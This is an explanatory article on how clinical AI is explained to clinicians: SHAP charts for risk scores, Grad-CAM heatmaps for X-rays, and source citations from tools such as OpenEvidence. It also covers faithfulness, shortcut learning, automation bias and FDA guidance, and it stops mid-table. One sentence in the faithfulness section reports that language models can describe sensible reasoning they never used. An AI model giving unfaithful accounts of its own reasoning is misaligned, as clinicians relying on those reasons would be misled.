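# Explaining Clinical AI to Clinicians: SHAP, Grad-CAM and Source Citations

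## Three kinds of clinical AI and what it means to explain them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Much of it now uses machine learning rather than rules written by an expert. A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusted until its outputs matched a large set of past examples. Such a model can be accurate even when a doctor can't tell why it produced a given output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain these outputs, and its methods differ with the kind of model. The explanation is usually a bar chart for a risk score computed from patient data, a coloured overlay for a reading of a medical image, and a list of references for an answer written by a language model.

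### A risk score, an X-ray reading and a written answer

A mortality model gives an intensive-care doctor the probability that a patient will die in hospital. It calculates this from a row of numbers, such as age, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood-test results. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) uses the vital signs that staff routinely record in the first 24 hours of a patient's stay.

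A similar tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, is already on the American market. It estimates whether a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis, a disordered immune response that can damage organs, or will develop it within 24 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2024. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses up to 22 inputs to sort patients into four risk categories. Patients in higher categories were more likely to die as well as to have sepsis. At hospitals that had no part in building the model, none of the patients in the low category died in hospital, compared with 1.9% in the medium, 8.7% in the high and 18.2% in the very high category. These percentages are based on 33 deaths among 698 patients.

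Such a tool typically shows a bar chart next to the score, with one bar per input. The length of each bar shows how far that input raised or lowered the patient's score. The bars usually show SHAP values, which divide a score among its inputs using a formula from game theory. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians the ImmunoScore's screen with and without SHAP values. The clinicians read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen that included them. Several of the researchers had also developed the tool. The study's main outcomes were comprehension and self-reported understanding, so it remains unclear whether the values improved anyone's decisions.

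In another case, an emergency doctor wants to know whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The software treats the image as a grid of brightness values, resizes and standardises it, and passes it through a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic. The network outputs a label or a probability. The doctor then sees the X-ray again under a heatmap, an overlay whose warm colours mark the regions that influenced the output, according to the method used to create the map. One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM, which builds the map from the last layer of the network that still contains information about position in the image.

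A hospital doctor, finally, wants to know which antibiotic to give a patient who has pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and failing kidneys. The doctor types the question as an ordinary sentence. A language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, puts out a few paragraphs of advice. In the United States the most widely used tool of this type is OpenEvidence. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* (2026) reports a study in the medical journal JAMA that counted 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the physicians' queries concerned treatment and management. (Three of the study's authors are OpenEvidence employees, and the company supplied the data.)

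OpenEvidence first searches for documents, and its model then writes an answer from them. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) call this retrieval-augmented AI in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. The tool explains its answers with source citations, which are references attached to statements and offered as support. These link to journal articles and clinical guidelines, and one emergency physician quoted in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* (2026) usually clicks through to the papers. Since July 2026, OpenEvidence has also graded the cited papers in many answers from A to D for the strength of their evidence, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* (2026).

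### Readable models and post hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can follow them by hand. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives decision trees and linear regression as examples. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is the systolic pressure below 100? is the patient over 70?) that ends in a prediction. Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To see why the output is high, a doctor can retrace the branches or redo the sum.

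The ImmunoScore is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions the software combines. Anyone could read a single tree, but nobody can keep the whole forest in mind and work out how the combined result changes as a patient's breathing rate climbs. Neural networks are even harder to follow because they have no readable parts. An image network typically contains millions of adjustable weights and a large language model billions, and one cannot expect any single weight to stand for "pneumonia" or "penicillin". Publishing all the weights would let an engineer check every multiplication, but it would not give the doctor a reason for the output that they could weigh against the rest of the patient's chart.

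Developers therefore turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output afterwards without changing the model. SHAP and Grad-CAM both work this way. A hospital can add such an explanation to a model it already has, but the explanation can be wrong even when the output is right. Abgrall and colleagues point out that post hoc methods are approximations and may rest on different features from the ones the model used. Source citations are a less clear case of post hoc explanation, because a retrieval-augmented tool retrieves the documents before it answers, and a citation describes a publication, not the model's computation.

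Researchers disagree about whether medicine should settle for post hoc explanations. In a review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) see a strong argument for using a readable model wherever its performance is comparable, and note that researchers increasingly contest the traditional view that readable models are less accurate. Readable models sometimes perform comparably on tables of patient data. Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, used logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, to predict sepsis outside intensive care, and report a gain in interpretability with no loss of performance. Images are harder because a single pixel, unlike a blood pressure reading, means nothing by itself, so a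 radiologist would learn very little from a weighted sum of pixels. Some researchers build networks that classify a region of an image by its resemblance to stored examples, but most of the imaging tools now in hospitals are black boxes with an explanation added afterwards.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one patient's score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many patients. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025), which presents a model that predicts death in intensive care, contains both. Its global explanation ranks inputs by how much they shifted the predicted risk on average across the whole group of patients. The ratio of two blood proteins, C-reactive protein and albumin, came first at 0.32, followed by a bedside severity score at 0.15 and a ratio of two infection markers at 0.12. Its local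 explanation concerns one patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.84. The protein ratio accounted for 0.31 of that score. A raised lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen, also increased the predicted risk for this patient, although lactate was not among the top three inputs overall.

The local account is the relevant one at the bedside. The global account is more useful to whoever decides if a hospital should run the model, because it can expose an input that should not be there. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that Deasy and colleagues trained to predict death in intensive care from a large database of hospital records, without selecting the inputs beforehand. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The visit probably did predict death in those records, but the predictions would drift if the hospital's visiting habits changed. A feature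 like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the disease, is called a shortcut.

Heatmaps and citations are local explanations. Each heatmap applies to one image and each citation to one statement, so a clinician would have to review many of them to learn anything about how the tool behaves in general.

### Which inputs, which region, which evidence

The bar chart, the heatmap and the reference give different kinds of information, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another. A bar chart of SHAP values shows which inputs moved a patient's score, and by how much. It provides no outside evidence that the score is right. If the model has learned something false about lactate, the chart will still show a long lactate bar.

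A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. Suppose it highlights the upper left chest of a patient with a collapsed lung. That area contains the lung and, very possibly, the tube a doctor inserted to drain the air around it. The heatmap would look much the same whichever of the two the network relied on. Aktas and colleagues report that networks for detecting collapsed lungs have relied on these drains, which makes the networks least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

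A source citation identifies published evidence for a statement. A clinician can read the source to check citation support, meaning whether the source backs the sentence that cites it. Citation support does not show how the model came to write the sentence, because the source would back it even if the model would have written the same words without it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The bar chart and the heatmap are meant to describe the model, but their descriptions may be convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

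An invented case shows how a heatmap can be plausible but unfaithful. A network reads the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia in the lower right lung and outputs a probability of 0.91. The heatmap highlights the lower right lung, the area the radiologist would have circled. When an engineer blanks out that area and reruns the image, the output falls only to 0.90. When the engineer restores the lung and blanks out the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the film, the output drops to 0.20. In the training data, the sickest patients had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so the word predicted pneumonia. Because the diagnosis happened to be correct, nothing about the case would have alerted the radiologist, but the next patient with the same pneumonia and no label on the film would get a low score.

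Real networks have taken shortcuts of this sort. Aktas and colleagues cite pneumonia and COVID-19 models that depended on signs of portable imaging. Abgrall and colleagues describe work by DeGrave and colleagues, who found, partly with heatmaps, that COVID-19 networks relied on the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Finding such shortcuts is the best argument for having heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights a letter is implausible, but if it is faithful, it shows that the model is broken.

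An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is the more dangerous of the two errors, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest it may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. A clinician's approval of a heatmap is therefore evidence only that the heatmap is plausible. The same caution applies to the reasons a language model gives for its own answer, which Aktas and colleagues warn can describe sensible reasoning that the model never used.

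Measuring faithfulness requires testing the model, and researchers have not settled on a test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls this measurement an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions. The engineer's blanking test is one such proxy, but an X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

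### Automation bias

These errors matter more because clinicians do not routinely catch them. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because a machine made it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow a machine's wrong advice. A radiologist who misses a nodule that the software failed to mark has made an error of omission. The FDA lists over-reliance among the health risks of sepsis software and requires the labelling to state that the output should not be the sole basis for a decision.

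Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate, so these figures cannot be applied to a working clinic.

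Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic accuracy than the other half, after statistical adjustment. Language models have improved a good deal since, but the errors were deliberate, so the result is still evidence of how physicians treat bad advice when they receive it.

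## What clinicians need from an explanation

An explanation could protect a clinician from wrong advice, but only if it contains something the clinician can check. Researchers have interviewed clinicians and watched them work to find out what that would be. Each study included only 3 to 19 clinicians, so the studies can show a range of needs but not how common each one is.

### What clinicians ask for

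In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, six from intensive care and four from emergency. Half were still in training. The researchers asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an unexpected alarm from a model predicting that a patient's heart was about to stop. They asked the emergency clinicians to imagine a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

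The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had driven the prediction, so that they could compare these with their own assessment and then decide whether to order tests, return to the bedside or intervene. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history, and how certain the prediction was for this patient. Some suggested that the tool should report only highly certain predictions, because they already received too many alarms. They would accept imperfect accuracy if someone could tell them why the model did worse in some cases. Examples of similar past patients, which are popular with researchers as explanations, held little appeal in an emergency because there was no time to study them and two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. All ten clinicians already knew something about machine learning tools, and they had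 only heard this tool described.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) used a simple made-up example to show 11 clinicians in the Netherlands three explanations: a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual (the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different prediction), and a readable model made of short, weighted rules.

Most of the clinicians preferred the bar chart because they could understand it at a glance. Its simplicity also made some suspicious, and one found it "not believable" for a decision that depends on many factors. Counterfactuals took longer to understand and raised a question about causes, since changing an input changes the model's prediction but may do nothing for the patient. The rules looked most like the clinicians' own reasoning, though two thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot. In five interviews,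 the clinician asked unprompted about the data behind the model and how its developers had tested it. The interviews lasted about half an hour, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to agree to one.

Asking clinicians what they need may be the wrong method, though. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked three hospital clinicians what kind of explanation they would need, but the clinicians couldn't tell them. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and didn't discuss it. For the second, it gave 1% again, but the clinicians had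 noticed some slightly worrying signs, and one of them asked to see what the model had seen in the video.

The researchers also watched the three clinicians disagree about an infant. The clinicians settled the matter almost without words, by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same thing. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that a clinician could replay the high-risk stretches. The third infant had an overall predicted risk of 8%, and the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own.

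For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another scored assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

The developers had assumed they would need SHAP, Grad-CAM or something similar. The graph is simpler than either because it just shows the model's own output for shorter pieces of video. It shows when the predicted risk rose but not which movement raised it. A clinician who sees a clenched fist at that moment may conclude that the fist raised the risk, which nobody has established. Sporsem and colleagues warn of this illusion of understanding, and add that clinicians who believe the model reasons as they do may blame themselves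 when its prediction differs from their judgement. Hanne's first reaction fits that description. The study covered nine infants at one clinic, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment. It examined whether they would trust and use the predictions, not whether their judgements improved. Two of the researchers were also participants, and the hospital and university may profit from the software.

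Clinicians also need information that no explanation of how a model works could provide. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 American physicians to think aloud over a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians asked for professional guidelines and published trials, their own hospital's rules, material for explaining a treatment to the patient, and contact details for people who could check the recommendation. All but one would have looked at the AI's recommendation last, after making an initial decision and comparing it with the guidelines.

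Their main reason was that they expected to be blamed. The physician quoted in the study's title felt more comfortable prescribing a drug after speaking to the patient's endocrinologist and recording the conversation. Another had testified in a malpractice case about a doctor who consulted a colleague, departed from the guidelines and was liable for the harm that followed. This physician expected a court to treat an AI's opinion like the colleague's. These are physicians' beliefs about the law, which Mansi and colleagues collected using a non-interactive mock-up.

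### Four jobs for an explanation

Clinicians want explanations to help them with four different tasks: checking an output against the patient, recognizing when the model can't handle a case reliably, choosing the next step, and justifying the decision to others.

To check an output, a clinician needs a pointer to something they can inspect, such as a blood test, a region of an image or a stretch of video. A bar chart of SHAP values can provide one. If the longest bar is for a breathing rate of 41, a nurse can count the patient's breaths and discover that somebody typed 41 instead of 14.

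The same chart gives little warning when a patient is unlike those the model was trained on. If a hospital uses a model trained on adults to assess a ten-year-old, the software will still produce a score and a tidy chart. A clinician would need to know who was in the training data, or to see a certainty score, which is what the Toronto and Dutch clinicians asked for. A certainty score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% certainty are right about 80% of the time.

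An explanation can be true but useless for choosing the next step. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a chart that highlights the patient's age when the clinician would do the same thing at any age. Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in the model. One of the American physicians described an anticoagulant that was affordable for most patients at their hospital but extremely expensive under another insurer.

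The Toronto clinicians saw explainability mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Justification was also central for the American physicians, who wanted to support their decisions with guidelines, trials and the recorded opinion of a specialist. A source citation is much better for this than a heatmap or a bar chart, since a long bar for lactate is unlikely to persuade a sceptical colleague that a treatment was right. But a decision that is easier to defend isn't necessarily correct, and a respectable reference can make bad advice more convincing.

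### From criteria to tests

The most detailed criteria come from medical imaging. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes five, called the Clinical XAI Guidelines. They are based on earlier research and a survey of 30 neurosurgeons, who used a mock-up of a tool that grades brain tumours from MRI scans. Only five of them gave interviews and seven wrote comments, so the criteria rest on less clinical opinion than readers might expect from a survey of 30.

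The first guideline is understandability, which means a clinician should be able to understand the explanation without technical knowledge. Clinical relevance means the explanation fits the way doctors reason about the task. Truthfulness means the same as faithfulness. Informative plausibility means the explanation looks sensible when the model is right and odd when it is wrong. Computational efficiency means the explanation arrives before the clinician has to act.

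Informative plausibility is a stricter requirement than plausibility. A method that always highlighted the tumour would produce very plausible heatmaps, even when the model had graded the tumour wrongly. Jin and colleagues therefore consider it dangerous to choose a method because doctors like how its explanations look.

They then tested 16 ways of making heatmaps, including Grad-CAM, on models that graded brain tumours or detected torn cartilage in the knee. The neurosurgeons easily understood what a heatmap was, but heatmaps only partly met the relevance criterion. A doctor reading a scan first locates a feature, then describes it and reasons about what it means, whereas a heatmap only locates it. One neurosurgeon could see which spots the map highlighted but not why they were important.

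To measure truthfulness, the researchers erased parts of each image in the order of importance given by the heatmap and recorded how the model's performance fell. If the heatmap is truthful, performance should collapse early, leaving a small area under the curve (AUPC). They compared this area with the one they got by erasing parts in random order:

ΔAUPC = AUPC(random order) − AUPC(heatmap order)

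A score of zero means the heatmap identified the important regions no better than chance. The best methods scored about 0.5 on brain tumours, but every method tested scored about zero on knees, so success on one task did not guarantee success on another. The test has the same weakness as the engineer's blanking test.

To measure informative plausibility, the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how far each heatmap agreed with medical knowledge about where to look and which type of scan to rely on. They then compared the scores for correct and wrong predictions. For brain tumours, the gap was largest with a method called occlusion, which had a median score of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. But the two groups still overlapped too much for a doctor to reliably spot errors from the heatmaps. For knees, there was no meaningful gap. The neurosurgeons' own ratings were no more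 reliable, because they hardly agreed on which heatmaps were good, scoring 0.009 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In a 2026 perspective in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Savage and colleagues proposed a newer framework with some of the same requirements. It requires explanations to be technically robust, adapted to the user and matched to the clinical task. A robust explanation identifies the features that influenced the output and changes logically when the image or the model changes. Adaptation is necessary because a specialist radiologist, a general practitioner and a nurse may each need a different amount of detail. A heatmap may suit a model that detects a collapsed lung, but comparable examples might better explain an estimate of a child's bone age, which has no single abnormality to highlight. If the software only measures an aneurysm, a box around the aneurysm may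 be enough.

Robustness resembles a criterion that Tonekaboni and colleagues had called consistency. An explanation should change when the prediction changes, but not because of a design choice with no clinical meaning. *Evaluating Explainability*, a medical imaging framework by FDA researchers, also includes consistency, along with plausibility and fidelity (another term for faithfulness).

Most of these criteria were written for charts and heatmaps, but they can be extended to source citations. They reduce to five tests.

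| Test | For a SHAP chart or heatmap | For a source citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does it describe what the model used (faithfulness)? | Does the source back the statement (citation support)? |
| Stability | Does it change when the model's behaviour changes, and only then? | Does the same question, asked again, lead to equally good sources? |
| Error detection | Does it look different when the output is wrong? | Does reading the source expose a wrong answer? |
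| Comprehension | Can a clinician read it correctly without technical training? | Can a clinician tell which statement the source is meant to support? |
| Usefulness | Does it help with the clinical task in the time available? | Can a clinician find and read the relevant passage in the time available? |

Accuracy comes first because the other tests depend on it. Clinicians who judge a model by its explanation assume that the explanation describes the model. If it doesn't, they may reject a correct reading because the heatmap looks strange, or accept a mistake because it looks sensible. Even an explanation that passed all five tests might not improve anyone's decisions, and only experiments with clinicians can show whether it does.

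### Explanation or validation

The five tests assess only the explanation, and a bad model can have a good explanation. Some researchers therefore think hospitals should focus less on explaining single predictions and more on validation, which means testing how often a model is right on patients who were not in its training data. The philosopher Alex John London put validation ahead of explanation in 2019, as did Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam in 2021.

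The case for validation is that if a model consistently outperforms clinicians, refusing to use it because nobody can explain it may harm patients. Abgrall and colleagues, who set out both sides of the dispute, give the example of the Hypotension Prediction Index, software that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. Its developers selected the inputs from millions of candidates, and its output has no simple physiological explanation. Abgrall and colleagues also cite a study in which people ranked accuracy above explainability for medical uses such as diagnosing a stroke. They add that intensive-care doctors often rely on intuition that they can't fully explain either. The Norwegian clinicians, for example, reached agreement by replaying a clip and pointing.

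A related objection is that explanations give the AI too much importance. Melissa McCradden, who had worked on the Toronto interviews, later wrote a review with the lawyer Ian Stedman about what makes a clinical decision reasonable. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, McCradden calls it "problematic" to require an explanation for every prediction with current methods. She and Stedman argue that a reasonable decision rests on all the available evidence and on the patient's wishes. A clinician should ask what the AI's output adds to these, and can do so without knowing how the model produced it. McCradden also points to evidence that explanations may nudge clinicians towards less accurate decisions when the AI is wrong.

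On the other side, Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that medicine needs explainability, citing technical, legal, medical and ethical reasons as well as the patient's point of view. Responsibility is central to this position. One of the Dutch clinicians asked how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought". A doctor who doesn't know the reasons for a recommendation also can't explain them to the patient, who then has less information when consenting to treatment.

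Validation can also miss a shortcut. A model that has learned to predict death from a priest's visit will do well on new patients at the same hospital, because the priest visits dying patients there. Testing at a second hospital might reveal a drop in accuracy but not its cause, whereas a global explanation would show the cause immediately. This supports explaining the model to the people who approve it more than it supports explaining every prediction at the bedside.

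The best argument for explaining single predictions is that validation yields only averages. If a model is right about 900 patients out of 1,000, a doctor can't learn from validation whether its prediction for the next patient is wrong. An explanation might show this, but only if it passes the error-detection test. Suppose the explanation looks odd for 15 of the 100 wrong predictions and 90 of the 900 correct ones. A doctor who rejected every prediction with an odd explanation would catch 15 errors but also reject 90 correct predictions, and would do better to ignore such explanations. The heatmaps that Jin and colleagues tested on knees did not separate correct predictions from wrong ones at all.

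In 2019, Rudin argued for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. One of the Dutch clinicians held a similar view and would use complex models only when simple ones are not good enough. This is a serious option for risk scores, and developers who choose a black box should show what the extra complexity gains. Readable models help much less with images or written answers. They also need validation, because a doctor can understand a rule that is wrong.

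### The comparison with drugs

Defenders of black-box AI often point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings they don't fully understand. Abgrall and colleagues use paracetamol as their example and extend the point to laboratory tests and MRI scanners. The comparison is right in one important way, because doctors trust paracetamol for what it does for patients, and a convincing account of its mechanism could not replace that evidence. Some clinicians already think of AI this way. Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust said that it comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved, as it does with laboratory equipment.

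But the evidence for a drug usually comes from a trial that compares patients who received it with patients who did not. Validation typically compares a model's predictions with what happened to past patients, which measures accuracy but not whether anyone benefits when doctors act on the predictions. The equivalent of a drug trial would be a trial in which some clinicians use the tool and others don't. One of the American physicians suggested adding a warning that the AI's recommendation did not come from systematic clinical trials, placing the recommendation below standard practice, and labelling it with the lowest grade of evidence.

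Unlike a drug, a model's output can also contradict the doctor's judgement. If a model puts a child's risk at 76% and three specialists consider it low, somebody has to decide which assessment to accept. A laboratory test is a closer comparison because it also gives a result for one patient. Doctors accept a potassium result without knowing how the analyser works, but they know the normal range, and the laboratory warns them if a damaged blood sample may have raised the result. Doctors could come to trust an unexplained model in the same way if it came with known error rates and a warning whenever a patient fell outside the group it was tested on.

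The comparison with paracetamol is weakest when a model moves to a new hospital. Patients differ in how they respond to paracetamol, but the tablet is chemically the same everywhere. A model's accuracy depends on how staff order tests, take X-rays and fill in records, so it can fall at a second hospital, or at the first one after a change of routine. A hospital that relies on validation instead of explanation therefore has to validate the model on its own patients, and to keep doing so for as long as it uses the model.

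## What regulators require

Under American law, software that makes recommendations to clinicians may escape regulation as a medical device if they can check the reasons for themselves. If they can't, it is a device, and its developer may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. Under European law, developers of high-risk AI must make their systems interpretable, and even then must put them through an assessment.

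### Independent review under American law

The American exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of it, issued on 29 January. This guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
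2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

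Independent review is the criterion that concerns explanation. The FDA recommends that, to meet it, developers first state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The use must not be time-critical, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

Developers should also list the medical information that the software needs. For each input, they should explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data have to be.

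Developers should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The explanation should name the general approach, such as a panel of experts, a statistical model or machine learning. It should describe the data so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resembled their own and whether the developers kept the test data separate from the data they used to build the algorithm. It should also report the results of clinical studies and identify any groups of patients for whom the software is untested or its performance varies widely.

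A developer could write all of this once, in a manual, but the FDA's remaining recommendation applies to each patient separately. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown, for instance because a value is missing, corrupted or unexpected. The Toronto clinicians had asked for much the same. The agency adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to this patient.

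These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians, so the most important information should come first, with further detail available to anyone who wants it. Some developers may need to test the result's usability with real users.

Developers have struggled with this criterion for years. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure demands in the previous guidance, from 2022, as "virtually impossible to meet". It was also unclear how a company could tell clinicians enough to check a recommendation without revealing proprietary information.

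The limit on time-critical use is also unclear. In January 2026, the FDA moved it from the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software makes, to the criterion on independent review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency kept its overall approach and still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. A commentary in National Law Review warns that the term could cover much of health care.

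### The kidney-failure example

The FDA illustrates independent review with software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney failure. The software compares the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record with clinical practice guidelines, then gives the clinician a list of treatment options.

This software passes because the clinician can follow each step. The developer has stated a non-urgent intended use and expects the clinician to have the time and training to understand the guidelines. The software identifies its inputs and the data quality needed to extract them properly from the record. Its documentation explains in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and names the guidelines, which report the clinical studies behind them. For each patient, the output shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria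 for a treatment and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

In a hypothetical case, the software lists a transplant and two forms of dialysis as options for a 58-year-old patient. Beside the transplant, it shows the guideline's criteria and the patient's data, and flags that the record contains no recent heart assessment. A kidney specialist can open the guideline, check that the software has applied it correctly and order the missing assessment. If the specialist knows that another hospital did the assessment last month, the gap in the record does no harm.

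The example is easy because the guideline supplies the reasons and the software only has to match a patient to them. A model that has learned its own rules from data has no such guideline. Another FDA example that passes is closer to this case. The software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition, based on their age and daily step count. It compares the patient's steps over time with those of similar people in its database, and warns the clinician if some days have no data or the daily counts vary a lot. A clinician can see what the algorithm is doing because it uses only two inputs, both familiar.

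A third tool, which recommends follow-up after a mammogram, fails the FDA's test. It uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The use isn't urgent, and the labelling describes the purpose, the users and the patients. But the FDA finds that clinicians can't tell exactly which information the software takes from the record or the report. They don't know whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases were spread across hospitals, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. They also can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

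The FDA comes closest to asking for something like a SHAP chart when it describes that last fault. A chart might fix that fault, but it would not fix the other two.

### What follows for the three tools

Software that analyses medical images is a device because it fails the first criterion. The FDA's examples include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe they are. Even measuring a structure counts as analysis. A tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia would therefore be a device even if its Grad-CAM heatmap were perfectly faithful. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that drafts a summary from findings a radiologist has already made, but it does intend to regulate software that identifies findings in the image itself.

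When the FDA classifies a risk score as a device, the urgency of the clinical decision matters more than the explanation. The FDA gives the example of software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, from patient information and raises an alarm. This software is a device because it produces a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, and a better explanation would change neither. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which predicts sepsis within 24 hours, would also be a device with or without its SHAP values.

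Software that predicts longer-term risk is more likely to avoid device regulation. The FDA describes a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Giving a single specific output would normally fail the third criterion, but since January 2026 the agency has said it won't enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, including independent review. If the same calculator predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The agency similarly distinguishes estimating the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, which helps with planning, from predicting death in hospital using near real-time measurements so that staff can intervene immediately.

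The FDA considers software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure to be time-critical, even when it uses daily readings of heart rate and blood pressure.

The agency justifies the limit by citing automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently. It supports this with a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that every explanation is equally slow to check. If a chart highlights the breathing rate, a nurse can check it in a minute, even during an emergency, whereas reading a clinical trial takes much longer. However, with a flat rule the FDA doesn't have to decide which explanations are quick enough to check, and the most dangerous software stays under review.

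Source citations fit the exemption best because the second criterion covers software that works with published studies and guidelines. Two of the FDA's examples show what the citations have to provide. Both tools search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, then produce a ranked list of approved drugs. The tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs qualifies for the exemption, but the one that ranks treatments for depression does not.

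| | Chemotherapy tool (passes) | Depression tool (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the patient's record | Identified | Identified |
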